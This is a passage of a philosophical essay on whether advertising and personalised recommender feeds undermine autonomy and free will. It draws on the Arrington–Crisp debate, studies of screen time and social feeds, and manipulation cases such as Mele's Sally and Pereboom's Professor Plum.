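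Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that hardly any wants would pass such a test. Beyond food, shelter and sex, people learn what to want from other people. Nobody would long for novels if nobody had ever written one, but few would conclude that literature is unimportant. Hayek accepted that producers try to shape people's tastes, but he thought each producer was one influence among many and could not determine what anyone wanted.

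Hayek is right that a desire can be learned and still matter. If learned desires were not people's own, almost none of Alice's desires would be hers, including her wish to speak French. But his reply leaves open whether some ways of teaching people to want things are worse than others, and a novelist and a subliminal message seem to influence desires in different ways. Galbraith also asked how much satisfying a want is worth. A person could fully identify with a desire for a tenth pair of trainers, and Galbraith could still say that society has better uses for the materials.

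### Arrington and Crisp

In the 1980s, philosophers took up the argument in terms of autonomy. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and behavior control*, defended advertising against the charge that it frequently violates consumers' autonomy. He began much as Hayek had. According to a college teaching outline, *Roger Arrington, "Advertising and Behavior Control"* (his first name was Robert), he pointed out that people get their desires for art, music and knowledge from their culture, and that these desires are clearly their own. He thought that identifying with a desire makes it one's own. Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), answered each of his points. By persuasive advertising, Crisp meant advertising that works on people's desires rather than informing them. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* covers the exchange in detail, and it is summarized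 below.

| | Arrington | Crisp |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous desire** | People accept most of the desires that advertising gives them, and buy again without regret | Most people also have a second-order desire not to be manipulated, and these desires conflict with it |
| **Rational choice** | Wanting a product for the feelings that come with it need not be irrational | A desire isn't rational if others induced it by techniques the person cannot accept |
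| **Free choice** | Advertising rarely makes people buy compulsively | People can't weigh their reasons if the real ones are unconscious |
| **Control** | To control buyers, an advertiser would have to ensure every condition necessary for the purchase | By that standard, an evil genius who makes someone dance a jig by exploiting an existing desire doesn't control them |

Arrington has the better argument about autonomous desire, but it depends on consumers' lack of regret. Repeat purchases prove little, because an unwilling addict also keeps buying. Crisp and Arrington both rely on Frankfurt's test, which concerns whether people want to act on a desire. Crisp's reply, however, appeals to the wish not to be manipulated, which concerns how the desire arose. Someone might resent the film that gave her a taste for a certain whisky and still be happy to go on drinking it. For some people the resentment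 will turn into a wish to be rid of the taste, and then the desire is no longer theirs in Frankfurt's sense, but Crisp would have to show that this is what usually happens.

On rational choice, Arrington is right about buyers who know they are paying for a feeling, and Crisp is right about buyers who don't know this. Crisp's rule is too broad, because a dishonest advertisement might frighten a cyclist into wanting a helmet, and that desire is sensible however it arises. But suppose someone buys cola because she has come to associate it with being young, though she would laugh at the suggestion that cola makes people younger. She can't check the real basis of her choice because she doesn't know what it is.

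Arrington's argument about free choice is clearly better than Crisp's. An unconscious motive may add to the cola's appeal, but the buyer would still put the can back if her doctor had told her to avoid sugar. Crisp claims that persuasive advertising removes the conditions of choice, but that would be true only if the hidden motive overrode all her other reasons.

Crisp has the better argument about control, because Arrington's definition is far too demanding. No manipulator creates every condition of what their victim does. But in Crisp's example an evil genius compels a dancer, while an advertiser usually makes a purchase only somewhat more likely, so a better definition of control might still not cover most advertising.

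Arrington and Crisp both discussed subliminal messages such as "Drink Coke". These messages owed their reputation to a story about an experiment on cinema audiences in New Jersey. Aylsworth notes that every attempt to replicate the experiment has failed and that critics have accused its researcher, James Vicary, of falsifying his data.

### Manipulation that a person would accept

Aylsworth agrees with Crisp that most persuasive advertising is objectionable, but thinks Crisp's argument condemns too much. One of his examples is Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist. The hypnotist succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear. This bypasses her reasoning, yet she is arguably more autonomous afterwards, because she has got rid of a desire she didn't want.

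He then compares two people who get all their news from social media. The sites Maya uses are designed to keep her reading, and they show her stories and advertisements that stir up her unconscious fears until she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo has told his favourite site that he would like to read more varied opinions, but he keeps returning to a few partisan outlets. The site shows him advertisements that subtly link wide reading with sex appeal. He starts to read more widely and says he does so because he enjoys the articles.

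To explain the difference, Aylsworth uses a test that the philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991. A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had been paying attention. The person's reflection must also be minimally rational and free from self-deception and from influences that inhibit it. Maya would have resisted if she had seen what the sites were doing. Ricardo might not have, although Aylsworth admits that Ricardo could welcome the result and still dislike the tactic.

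This improves on Crisp's account because it allows people to disagree about which influences they mind. An app's reminders to keep up a streak of German lessons are designed to manipulate the user, but Aylsworth says he would gladly consent to them. He adds that endorsing the app isn't enough. Someone who exercises because an app prompts them should also ask why they want to exercise, since the reason may be an unhealthy ideal of how bodies should look.

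His verdict on current advertising rests on the claim that most consumers wouldn't accept profit as a good reason for manipulating their desires. That seems hasty, since people know why a bakery lets the smell of bread drift into the street, and few of them resent it. They are more likely to object to particular methods, such as stirring up their fears. Their reaction may also depend on how fully someone describes the process. Alice might not mind hearing that she saw the concert because she likes the band, but she might mind a great deal if she also heard that people like her click more when they feel left out.

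### Whether targeting makes it worse

Most of these arguments apply equally to billboards. Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, thinks this is true of the whole debate and that personalised advertising is no worse for autonomy than generic advertising. He imagines a retailer that can't sell its bread makers. It could email advertisements to random addresses, or it could email only people whose data suggest they are likely to buy and display the bread maker more prominently when they visit its website.

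Some critics object that the retailer predicts what people want without their consent. Holmen answers with the example of a shoe shop assistant who has noticed that a regular customer always chooses shoes with laces. When the customer buys a pair sold without laces, the assistant offers him some. The assistant has predicted his preferences without asking, and has done nothing wrong.

Others object that personalised advertisements narrow people's choices. Holmen replies that an advertisement for one shampoo leaves every other shampoo on sale. The advertisement may not mention the alternatives, but if autonomy required full information, hardly any purchase would be autonomous. A personalised advertisement can even show someone an option they didn't know they had.

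The remaining objection is that personal data help sellers exploit people's irrationality. Holmen points out that sellers also do this without personal data. For example, a retailer can show everyone a deluxe bread maker first, so that the ordinary one looks cheap. He also rejects the idea that personalised advertisements are worse because nobody can tell which bias they exploit. If a machine rewrote an advertisement to exploit any of a hundred biases and sent it to random people, they could not tell which bias it exploited either.

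Holmen is right about the shampoo and mostly right about the shoelaces, although the customer can see how the assistant knew what to offer, while Alice couldn't see how Sharely's software set its timing. His bread maker cases are less convincing because they leave out timing. The legal scholar Ryan Calo had worried about sellers who know which biases each person is most prone to and at what time of day that person is too tired to resist. Holmen accepts that a purchase made under such conditions isn't fully autonomous, but he denies that it is worse than one made because a generic advertisement exploited the same bias.

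This may be true of each purchase, but targeting can also increase the number of people affected. Suppose that at any moment 5 per cent of people would respond to an advertisement for an expensive loan against their better judgement. A lender that sends the advertisement to 1,000 random people reaches 50 who are susceptible. If personal data let the lender find 1,000 people of whom 30 per cent are susceptible, it reaches 300. The effect on each of them is the same, but six times as many people suffer it. Holmen concedes that a larger number of violations would make personalised advertising worse, and says that whether it produces them is an open empirical question. His argument therefore shows that targeting isn't a new kind of threat to autonomy, but leaves open that it could be a much bigger threat than untargeted advertising.

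Holmen also cites Kim, Barasz and John (2019), who found that advertisements work less well when people recognise that the advertisements use personal information in a way that seems inappropriate. He mentions this as a reason to doubt that exploiting personal weaknesses will be profitable. The finding also bears on Christman's test, because people who turn against an advertisement once they see how it reached them are doing what Maya would have done. Generic advertisements don't use personal information, so people have no such discovery to make.

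Targeting can also work in the consumer's favour. Someone who has spent a week comparing bread makers already wants one, so an advertisement aimed at her creates less desire than a television campaign would, and Galbraith's complaint hardly applies. But appealing to an existing desire doesn't always help the person who has it, as when a gambling addict sees a betting advertisement just after a loss. On Frankfurt's account, targeting is most dangerous here because it can determine which of a person's existing desires moves them to act. The addict and the woman comparing bread makers may both click, but they differ in whether they are glad of the advertisement the next day, which a system trained on clicks doesn't measure.

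### What people would choose for themselves

Some experiments have come close to measuring whether a desire is the person's own. In a 2022 study of digital addiction, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set screen time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Brown reports that 78 per cent of participants set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. Over twelve weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.

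Someone who sets a limit on their screen time today expects to want more tomorrow and wants not to act on that desire. This is a second-order desire of the kind Frankfurt describes, and most participants had one. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict tries everything and fails, whereas the participants succeeded once they had a suitable tool. This looks more like weakness of will than compulsion, at least for most of them. They also kept 84 per cent of their screen time. Because the experiment measured time on phones, it can't show how much of the unwanted use was due to personalised ranking and how much to having a phone within reach.

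People can also regret that a product exists without disowning their desire to use it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues first reported in 2023 that many of the university students they studied used TikTok or Instagram but would have preferred a world without that platform. They stayed largely because everyone else was there. Such a student may think that using Instagram is the right thing to do, given that her friends use it. On Watson's account, she is acting on her values even though she wishes her circumstances were different.

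In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users to compare the posts the platform's algorithm chose for them with those they would have seen if the newest posts came first. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. Users said these posts made them think worse of their political opponents. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility decreased, but the new selection risked showing people more posts from their own side.

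These results bear on Brown's claim that recommender systems frustrate second-order desires by design. He imagines scrolling past one video and then watching another for twelve seconds. He might have watched because he enjoyed it, because he hated it, or only because his spouse was talking to him and he had stopped scrolling. He might also think such videos are a waste of time. In every case the system records twelve seconds and recommends more of the same. The economist Amartya Sen made the underlying point in the 1970s when he wrote that an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed.

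Brown shows that behaviour is weak evidence of what people want to want, but a system that relies on it will still mostly serve people well if they mostly watch what they are content to watch. Milli and colleagues' finding that people preferred the algorithm's choices suggests that this happens fairly often. Because the system relies on behaviour, though, it has no way to detect when it serves people badly. It would presumably do most harm where people pay attention to things they don't approve of, as they seem to with political anger.

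One remedy is to ask people what they want. Brown discusses surveys and independent services that would rank a user's feed by rules the user had chosen. But many people ignore the controls they already have. This may not mean they are content, since someone who wants to scroll less may also not want to spend time adjusting settings. The screen time experiment suggests that people will use a control if it is simple and binding.

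### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown thinks that recommender systems can also have good effects. People have to know what their second-order desires are to act on them, and he thinks a feed can help with this, as other people often do. His example is Ellie House, a BBC journalist who noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". She came to realise that she was bisexual.

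The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms settle such questions. If a wristband analyses a person's voice and reports anger, and she concludes from the report that she is angry, he thinks she has abandoned the task of making up her own mind. Brown replies that House didn't defer to Netflix in this way, because the recommendations prompted her to ask a question that she then answered herself.

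The more serious problem is that people usually don't know why they see particular content. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative, is annoyed with herself, and sees less of her relatives. In fact, she got the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Her decision to see less of her family may be sincere, but it rests on a mistaken belief about herself.

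Brown therefore wants platforms to explain their recommendations as well as let people control them. He sees that these aims can conflict. If Spotify had played House only what she asked for, she would probably never have found the playlist. He suggests that a platform could tell users which group they resemble and ask whether they want more of what that group likes. This would have helped Farah if the explanation had mentioned her address.

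### When the second-order desire is a product too

House and Farah both changed their minds about who they wanted to be, and in each case a feed set off the change. This is a difficulty for any account that identifies people's real desires as the ones they endorse, because the feed may also have shaped what they endorse.

Richard Lippke made this objection to Arrington in 1989. According to Aylsworth, Lippke argued that advertising promotes desires for particular products and also uncritical acceptance of a consumer's way of life. If it succeeds, people will approve of the desires it gives them. The argument also weakens Hayek's point that every producer competes with many other influences. Car makers and travel companies want people to buy different things, but they all encourage people to look for happiness in buying something.

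Andrew Sneddon went further in 2001, arguing that advertising makes people less able to imagine other ways of living, and so less able to question their idea of a good life. Anne Cunningham replied that by his standard almost any ideology would destroy autonomy, including Catholicism, since Catholics have little reason to look for values outside their faith. Aylsworth suspects that this is a straw man. He says that holding an ideology doesn't make people less autonomous if they came to hold it autonomously. If so, people's present endorsement of an ideology doesn't show that they hold it autonomously, because that depends on how they came to hold it.

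Frankfurt sees nothing incoherent in someone else being responsible for a person's having the will they want. On his view, if an advertiser gave a man both his desire for a watch and his wish to be moved by that desire, the man still buys the watch of his own free will, and the advertiser may share the responsibility. Requiring the man to be satisfied with this second-order desire doesn't change the result, since a thorough enough campaign could make him satisfied.

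Watson's account seems to do better, because it distinguishes values from desires that people merely absorb. Someone brought up to think divorce is wicked may still be averse to it after concluding that there is no reason to stay married, and Watson says that this aversion is not one of their values. But the distinction works only for people who have come to disagree with what they were taught. Those who absorbed the teaching completely would defend it even when thinking calmly, so Watson would have to count it among their values. Christman's test has a similar limit, because it depends on whether people would accept the way a desire developed, and they have to judge this by the values they have now. Philosophers have invented cases of implanted values to make this objection.

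Alice's wish to be someone who studies French in the evenings must also have a source. Most people would readily call it hers if a teacher had inspired it. But if months of advertisements for a language app had produced it, she could endorse it just as wholeheartedly and defend it just as calmly, and neither Frankfurt's account nor Watson's would give her a reason to trust it less.

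## What cases of total manipulation show about ordinary advertising

Alice could endorse her wish to study French just as firmly whether it came from a teacher or from months of advertisements. To find out whether this difference matters, philosophers imagine people who acquired their values in far stranger ways. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes two such people, both invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele.

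Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals, but he wasn't wholehearted about it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted. He succeeded, and today he stalked and killed a homeless man.

Sally went to bed one of the kindest people on Earth. Her values left no room for a desire to seriously harm anyone. While she slept, a team of psychologists replaced those values with Chuck's but left her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly. She sees no good reason to hold back as long as she can get away with it, and she kills him that afternoon.

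At the time of the killings, Chuck and Sally have similar values, endorse what they do, and may be equally good at recognising reasons and acting on them. Yet many people judge that only Chuck is responsible. If that judgment is right, someone can respond to reasons, act on desires she endorses, and still lack free will because of how she got her values.

On this view, responsibility is partly historical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a sunburn. A burn from a lamp might look and feel the same, but it isn't a sunburn because the sun didn't cause it. Philosophers who reject the historical view think responsibility is more like weight, which depends only on how a thing is now.

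### Mele's condition

People can normally assess their values, and then endorse them or try to change them. The psychologists changed Sally's values without engaging any of these capacities, which is what Mele means by bypassing. In 1995 he proposed that people don't govern themselves if bypassing has left them with values they are practically unable to give up. His proposal doesn't require people to have examined all their values in order to govern themselves, which hardly anyone has done.

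Bypassing alone can't be enough to remove responsibility. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, points out that many everyday influences may bypass these capacities, and most people still seem responsible for most of what they do. He discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A few times a day, Carl feels a medium-strength urge to eat one, which he can always resist. Suppose a manipulator produces one such urge a day by flashing subliminal "snack" messages at him, and Carl gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating the snack depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose in the usual way.

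Mele's later condition, from 2019, is therefore much narrower. In slightly simplified form, a person is not directly responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recently, bypassing that the person didn't consent to and wasn't responsible for suddenly and radically changed their values, which made the act attractive.
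4. Because of this change, the person either can't bring themselves to do anything else, or can do so only because of other values that came from the same bypassing.

The word "directly" excludes responsibility that comes wholly from an earlier act, such as hiring the psychologists oneself. The inability in the last condition is the kind Martin Luther supposedly expressed by saying "Here I stand, I can do no other". Nothing is wrong with the person's reasoning, but given their values, they can't see the alternatives as acceptable.

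Sally meets all four conditions, but Carl doesn't, because he wanted snacks long before anyone flashed messages at him. He might lack responsibility for some other reason, but these conditions don't excuse him.

### Owning the way one decides

Fischer and Ravizza add a historical requirement to reasons-responsiveness. They think the process behind a choice must belong to the person, and that people come to own these processes by taking responsibility for them, usually as they grow up. To do this, people have to recognise that their choices affect the world and accept that others may fairly resent them for some of those choices. They must also have come to these beliefs in an appropriate way, which rules out brainwashing and trickery. Sally had taken responsibility for the way she used to decide, but not for the process the psychologists replaced it with overnight.

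One objection to requiring that people see themselves as responsible is that a person could then escape responsibility by never doing so. A man who shrugs off the harm he does seems worse for it, and we may blame him partly for his indifference. Mele's condition avoids this problem because it only specifies which histories rule out responsibility, whatever people think of themselves. Another objection is that a skilled manipulator could cause someone to take responsibility, slowly enough that the change looks like growing up. Incompatibilists have built their best-known arguments around manipulators of this sort.

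### From manipulation to determinism

The incompatibilist Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which Professor Plum murders White for selfish reasons. In each, Plum responds to reasons and endorses the desire he acts on.

| | What causes Plum to decide as he does |
|---|---|
| **Case 1** | Just before he starts to think, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. He would not have killed White otherwise. |
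| **Case 2** | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason egoistically, and he has lived a seemingly normal life since. |
| **Case 3** | His community indoctrinated him throughout his childhood to reason this way. |
| **Case 4** | He grew up normally in a deterministic universe. |

Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility, so if Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, he isn't responsible after an ordinary upbringing either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility in every case is that causes beyond his control determined what he did.

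Mele's own argument needs only one case. A goddess called Diana knows the laws of nature and the whole state of her deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time, so she assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) in a woman called Mary. Diana has worked out that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who will do exactly what brings the event about. Ernie turns out sane, reflective and unusually self-controlled. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, states the argument like this:

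1. Ernie doesn't act freely, and he isn't morally responsible for anything he does.
2. The unusual origin of Ernie's zygote makes no significant difference to his freedom or responsibility, compared with an ordinary conception in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion and is neutral between compatibilism and incompatibilism. But Ernie is a harder case for historical theories than Sally. He had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she acted, and he later examined his values and took responsibility for his choices like anyone else.

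### Looking for a difference

Compatibilists can take the soft line, accepting that the manipulated person isn't responsible but arguing that ordinary people have something this person lacks, even in a deterministic universe. This works well for Sally. It also has some force against Pereboom's first case, because reasoning requires some thoughts to lead to others, and it isn't clear that Plum's thoughts do this when someone else controls what goes on in his head. De Marco cites several critics for this point, including Demetriou, who concludes in *The Soft-line Solution* that Pereboom's argument is untenable. Buckareff goes further in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that Plum isn't acting intentionally at all.

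Pereboom could reply by having the neuroscientists intervene less, so that Plum's decision comes mostly from his own thoughts. But then people may become less sure that Plum is innocent. Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, compares a small enough intervention to a spike in blood sugar or an unexpected remark about someone's abusive father. Either might affect what a person decides without seeming to take away their control.

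Most people who have discussed the zygote argument accept its second premise, but Schlosser rejects it. He points out that Diana couldn't control thirty years of Ernie's life through the make-up of a zygote alone. Ernie will meet countless situations, and each has to interact with his character exactly as she planned, so she must have matched the zygote to everything it would ever encounter. Schlosser counts this matching as an indirect form of manipulation, and nobody has done it for people in an ordinary deterministic universe.

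He then asks when it matters that someone has arranged another person's circumstances. Suppose that Diana leaves the birth and upbringing of a man called Eduard alone. Years later she sets up a situation in which she knows he will make a promise and break it. Eduard seems just as responsible as he would be if the situation had come about by chance. Schlosser explains this by distinguishing three kinds of circumstances:

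- Formative circumstances shape people in ways they aren't responsible for, as many childhood experiences do.
- Transformative circumstances change people in ways for which they are partly responsible.
- Eliciting circumstances only bring out the character that someone already has.

Eduard's promise belongs in the last group. Schlosser thinks that if Diana had arranged all of Eduard's circumstances, including his childhood, this would clearly have affected his freedom. That is less obvious than he suggests, because chance could have given Eduard exactly the same childhood and made him the same man. Schlosser is right only if it matters that somebody planned Eduard's circumstances.

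### Whether another person's control matters

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) examines several theories on which manipulation reduces responsibility because it subjects a person to someone else's will. In one of them, Gideon Yaffe (2003) imagines a captor who keeps a child in a dark room for years to make him docile towards a monarch, and compares him with a child who suffers the same confinement through bad luck. Both grow up docile. If the unlucky child had started to turn out differently, nothing would have stopped him, whereas the captor would have noticed such a change in his prisoner and corrected it. Yaffe concludes that fewer lives are open to the prisoner.

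Theories like this can explain why Ernie seems less responsible than someone with an ordinary origin. They are less convincing when a natural force does what a manipulator did. Natalie is as kind as Sally was until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her values in the same way. She too wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. Most people who excuse Sally will want to excuse Natalie, although nobody controlled her. Defenders of these theories often accept that Natalie is responsible, but this seems hard to believe. De Marco and Cyr add that a manipulator might die as soon as the new values are in place. The victim would then be under nobody's supervision but would seem no freer.

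Xiaofei Liu argues that manipulators matter to moral responsibility. In Liu's version of the Plum case, much of Plum's character comes from random radio signals sent by a machine that nobody designed. Liu thinks this Plum is no different from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, and is therefore responsible. De Marco replies that Plum's responsibility depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly replace his values with murderous ones, he is in Sally's position. If they only prompt him, as a provoking remark from a friend might, he is responsible, and would still be responsible if a manipulator had sent them. De Marco's view is more convincing because it treats Sally and Natalie alike. It also implies that the size and kind of the change matter more than who caused it.

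### Accepting that the victim is responsible

The hard line holds that the manipulated person is responsible, and Frankfurt takes it even for people whose characters a manipulator has replaced. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether these are natural forces or other people's designs. He would therefore have to hold Sally responsible for murder, which is hard to accept.

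Others have tried to make this position easier to accept. McKenna recommends reading Pereboom's cases backwards, starting with the ordinary Plum of Case 4. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible and, if neighbouring cases really don't differ, shouldn't be certain that the Plum of Case 1 isn't responsible either. Supporters of this approach often mention new parents and religious converts, some of whom report radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled. McKenna has also suggested that someone like Sally is responsible for what she does but not for being the kind of person who would do it, and so has less to answer for than Chuck.

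Fischer suggests that people who excuse manipulated agents are noticing a loss of autonomy, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. This may not fully explain Sally's case, since many people would object to punishing her, not merely feel that someone had interfered with her life. Moore (2024) argues in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* that recent attempts to defend the hard line fail.

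Compatibilists can reply differently to different cases. Those who accept a historical condition usually take the soft line on Sally and have to take the hard line on Ernie, unless Schlosser is right. That combination is reasonable because Sally lost the values with which she could have judged her new ones, while Ernie always had a working ability to question his. Ernie's case remains disturbing mostly because Diana knew how it would turn out.

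### If determinism rules out free will

If instead Pereboom is right and determinism is true, then Alice's purchase was unfree, but so is every other choice, and Sharely did not take away any freedom she had.

Pereboom and other incompatibilists who use the manipulation argument need the premise that manipulated people are no less free than ordinary people in a deterministic universe. Anyone who thinks that advertising removes free will in some special way has to deny that premise, and so can't use the argument. Stephen Kearns raises a similar dilemma for manipulation arguments in general. If the manipulation itself removes responsibility, the victim differs from ordinary people and the argument doesn't refute compatibilism. If it doesn't, incompatibilists should be able to make their case without mentioning manipulators.

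Incompatibilists who think that people do have free will, because determinism is false, still need an account of which influences remove freedom, and they could adopt something like Mele's. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case of Mele's in which manipulators treat a woman called Paru much as they treated Sally. In Paru's universe, however, the past and the laws of nature leave it open until the last moment whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. She kills one of them, and she still doesn't seem responsible. Indeterminism therefore doesn't keep people responsible for their actions when manipulators have replaced their values.

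Someone who agrees with Pereboom could still care a great deal about advertising. He denies that anyone deserves blame merely for having done wrong, but he accepts that other kinds of responsibility are compatible with determinism, such as being a suitable person to reason with and make demands of. Even in a deterministic universe, people can have more or less autonomy in Graff's sense, so a feed that kept Alice from her French could reduce hers.

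### From Sally to Alice

For compatibilists, the question is how much Alice's situation resembles Sally's. It has more in common with Carl's, as the table shows.

| | Sally | Carl | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How much changes** | Her central values | One urge a day | Her mood and plans for an evening |
| **How the change happens** | Overnight, all at once | In brief, repeated episodes | While she scrolls, perhaps over many evenings |
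| **Whether she or he can resist** | Only, if at all, with implanted values | Yes, and he usually does | Yes, with values she already had |
| **What the influence works on** | Nothing she previously wanted | An ordinary liking for snacks | A liking for the band and for nights out |

Alice fails Mele's first condition, since her values never ruled out going to a concert. In Schlosser's terms, the advertisement was an eliciting circumstance. She meets Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement, because she has known since childhood that she sometimes acts on a mood and that people may hold it against her. She didn't know how Sharely timed the advertisement, but that doesn't affect ownership, which concerns how she herself makes decisions.

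Philosophers didn't design these cases with advertisements in mind. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) says that nudging is not the kind of manipulation at issue in them. De Marco, however, imagines a Plum whom weak signals influence throughout his life, but never leave unable to give up a value or to do otherwise. He doubts that this Plum would lack responsibility, and says the signals may be no different from marketing techniques, product design and nudges. He adds that researchers dispute how well nudges work, although there is good evidence that some do.

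The four differences in the table aren't equally reassuring. Alice's ability to resist matters most, because it means her own values can still affect what she does. It also helps that the influence appeals to something she already wants, although this would help less if it appealed to an addiction.

Gradual change is reassuring only when it gives people time to notice it and object. Otherwise, a slow influence can go deeper than a sudden one, as it does in Pereboom's third case. In a 1987 essay, Gary Watson discussed a real murderer, Robert Harris, whose life before he killed two boys had been almost nothing but abuse and imprisonment. Watson observed that people who learn about this history become ambivalent about blaming Harris, even though the crime appals them just as much. He did not claim that the history had left Harris incapable of responsible action.

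This problem is more pressing for young people. Mele's 2019 condition covers people who have had settled values for years and then suddenly lose them. It doesn't cover a girl who gets her first ideas about beauty and success from a feed, because she has no earlier values to lose. Schlosser argues that people are not responsible for how such formative circumstances shape them. But parents and schools also form children's values before the children can judge them, so this alone can't make her unfree as an adult. Her freedom depends on whether she becomes able to question what she has absorbed. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji similarly distinguishes upbringings that help children evaluate their values from those that hold this ability back, as when adults beat a child into being sweet.

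Yaffe's prisoner is harder to distinguish from Alice, because Sharely's network records what she does and adjusts what she sees next. Yaffe allows that such tracking needn't involve an intention. But the captor wants the prisoner to have one particular character and corrects every departure from it. Sharely's network is trained to increase viewing time and clicks, so if Alice started watching French lessons every night, it would probably show her more of them. Yaffe also thinks that weak manipulators don't remove freedom. He describes a monarch who is determined to prevent a prisoner's rescue but can't control his own servants. A ticket seller has even less control over Alice if its best-timed advertisement fails with 97 people in 100.

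The historical condition also applies to her wish to learn French. If advertisements for a language app first made her want to learn, and she could have lost interest after a few lessons but didn't, the wish is hers in every way that Sally's wish to kill was not. It would be different if the app had somehow made her unable to give up the wish.

### Less responsible, but still responsible

So far the choice has been between a person who is responsible and one who isn't. Patrick Todd, who doubted that most marketing counts as manipulation, argued in 2011 that incompatibilists had been trying to prove more than they needed. Imagine a witness to White's murder who rates Plum's blameworthiness at 7 out of 10, and then learns that neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life. Incompatibilists had wanted the witness to lower the rating to 0. Todd thinks a drop to 6 would do, and argues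 as follows:

1. If the programming reduces Plum's blameworthiness, then ordinary determinism reduces people's blameworthiness too.
2. If determinism reduces blameworthiness, compatibilism is false.
3. The programming does reduce Plum's blameworthiness.
4. So compatibilism is false.

The second premise seems open to the objection that someone who deserves less blame still deserves some. Todd responds by challenging compatibilists to explain why determinism would reduce blame without eliminating it. They might say that our characters are partly the result of things beyond our control. But if determinism is true, our characters are entirely the result of such things, and Todd thinks that if partial influence reduces blame, complete influence should eliminate it.

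In *A maneuver around the modified manipulation argument*, Tierney (2012) replies that Todd has helped his opponents. If responsibility comes in degrees, compatibilists can agree that Plum differs from an ordinary murderer without agreeing that he is innocent. They can then explain much of the intuition behind Pereboom's original argument as a sense that Plum deserves less blame.

They still have to say what reduces it. Martin Montminy and Daniel Tinney have a good answer for Pereboom's first case. They argue that doing the right thing is harder for Plum in this case than for most people, since he would refrain from murder in only a small proportion of similar situations. Difficulty comes in degrees, and determinism doesn't make everything equally difficult. If they're right, Todd's first premise is false in this case, because an ordinary person in a deterministic universe may find it easy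 not to kill anyone.

The same measure can be applied to advertising. In the invented ticket auction, good timing raised the proportion of viewers who clicked from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. If these figures also described how one person would act across 100 similar evenings, she would resist on 97 of them instead of 99. Resisting would be only slightly harder for her, so any reduction in her responsibility should also be slight. But the timing may affect some people much more than others. The figures would be the same if it made no difference to 98 viewers and was nearly irresistible for the other two.

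De Marco thinks that responsibility may shrink gradually as bypassing changes more of a person's values or leaves them less able to do otherwise. He also cites an argument by Alex Kaiserman, which suggests that people could become less sensitive to reasons in general when influences help cause their acts without giving them reasons. Someone surrounded by well-timed prompts might then be a little less responsible for many small choices. This is plausible, but tiredness, hunger and music in shops have the same effect, and we rarely consider them when deciding whom to blame.

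### Moody's threat from everyday manipulation

Moody, whose relative Antonio acts on what he has read about vaccines and stolen elections, makes the most direct attempt to apply the problem of manipulation to ordinary life. He distinguishes his argument from the usual one, in which unlucky people resemble manipulated people because neither group chose the character they started with. Compatibilists usually reply that adults can become responsible for themselves by regulating who they are. Moody thinks manipulation through social media can affect people who already have this ability. They seem to be responsible adults, but their values may come directly from manipulation. He calls this valuational manipulation.

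His evidence consists of three psychological findings. The first, choice blindness, became known through a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. The same group later got similar results by altering people's answers to political questions, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as indifference to strangers' faces.

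The truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer, has held up well when retested. Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr found it again in a preregistered study in 2021, although it was weaker after a month than it was immediately. The effect is usually modest, and much of the research uses trivia that people have little reason to care about. Confirmation bias is harder to test this way because the term covers several habits, including looking for evidence that supports one's own side and judging opposing evidence more harshly.

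Even if all three findings are sound, they don't show that anyone has bypassed Antonio's capacity to assess his beliefs. Confirmation bias operates while he is assessing them. When he reads an article about vaccine safety and hunts for its flaws, he is still using his judgement, though badly. Choice blindness shows that people can be poor at noticing when someone has tampered with a record of their views, but a feed that shows Antonio false stories doesn't tamper with such a record.

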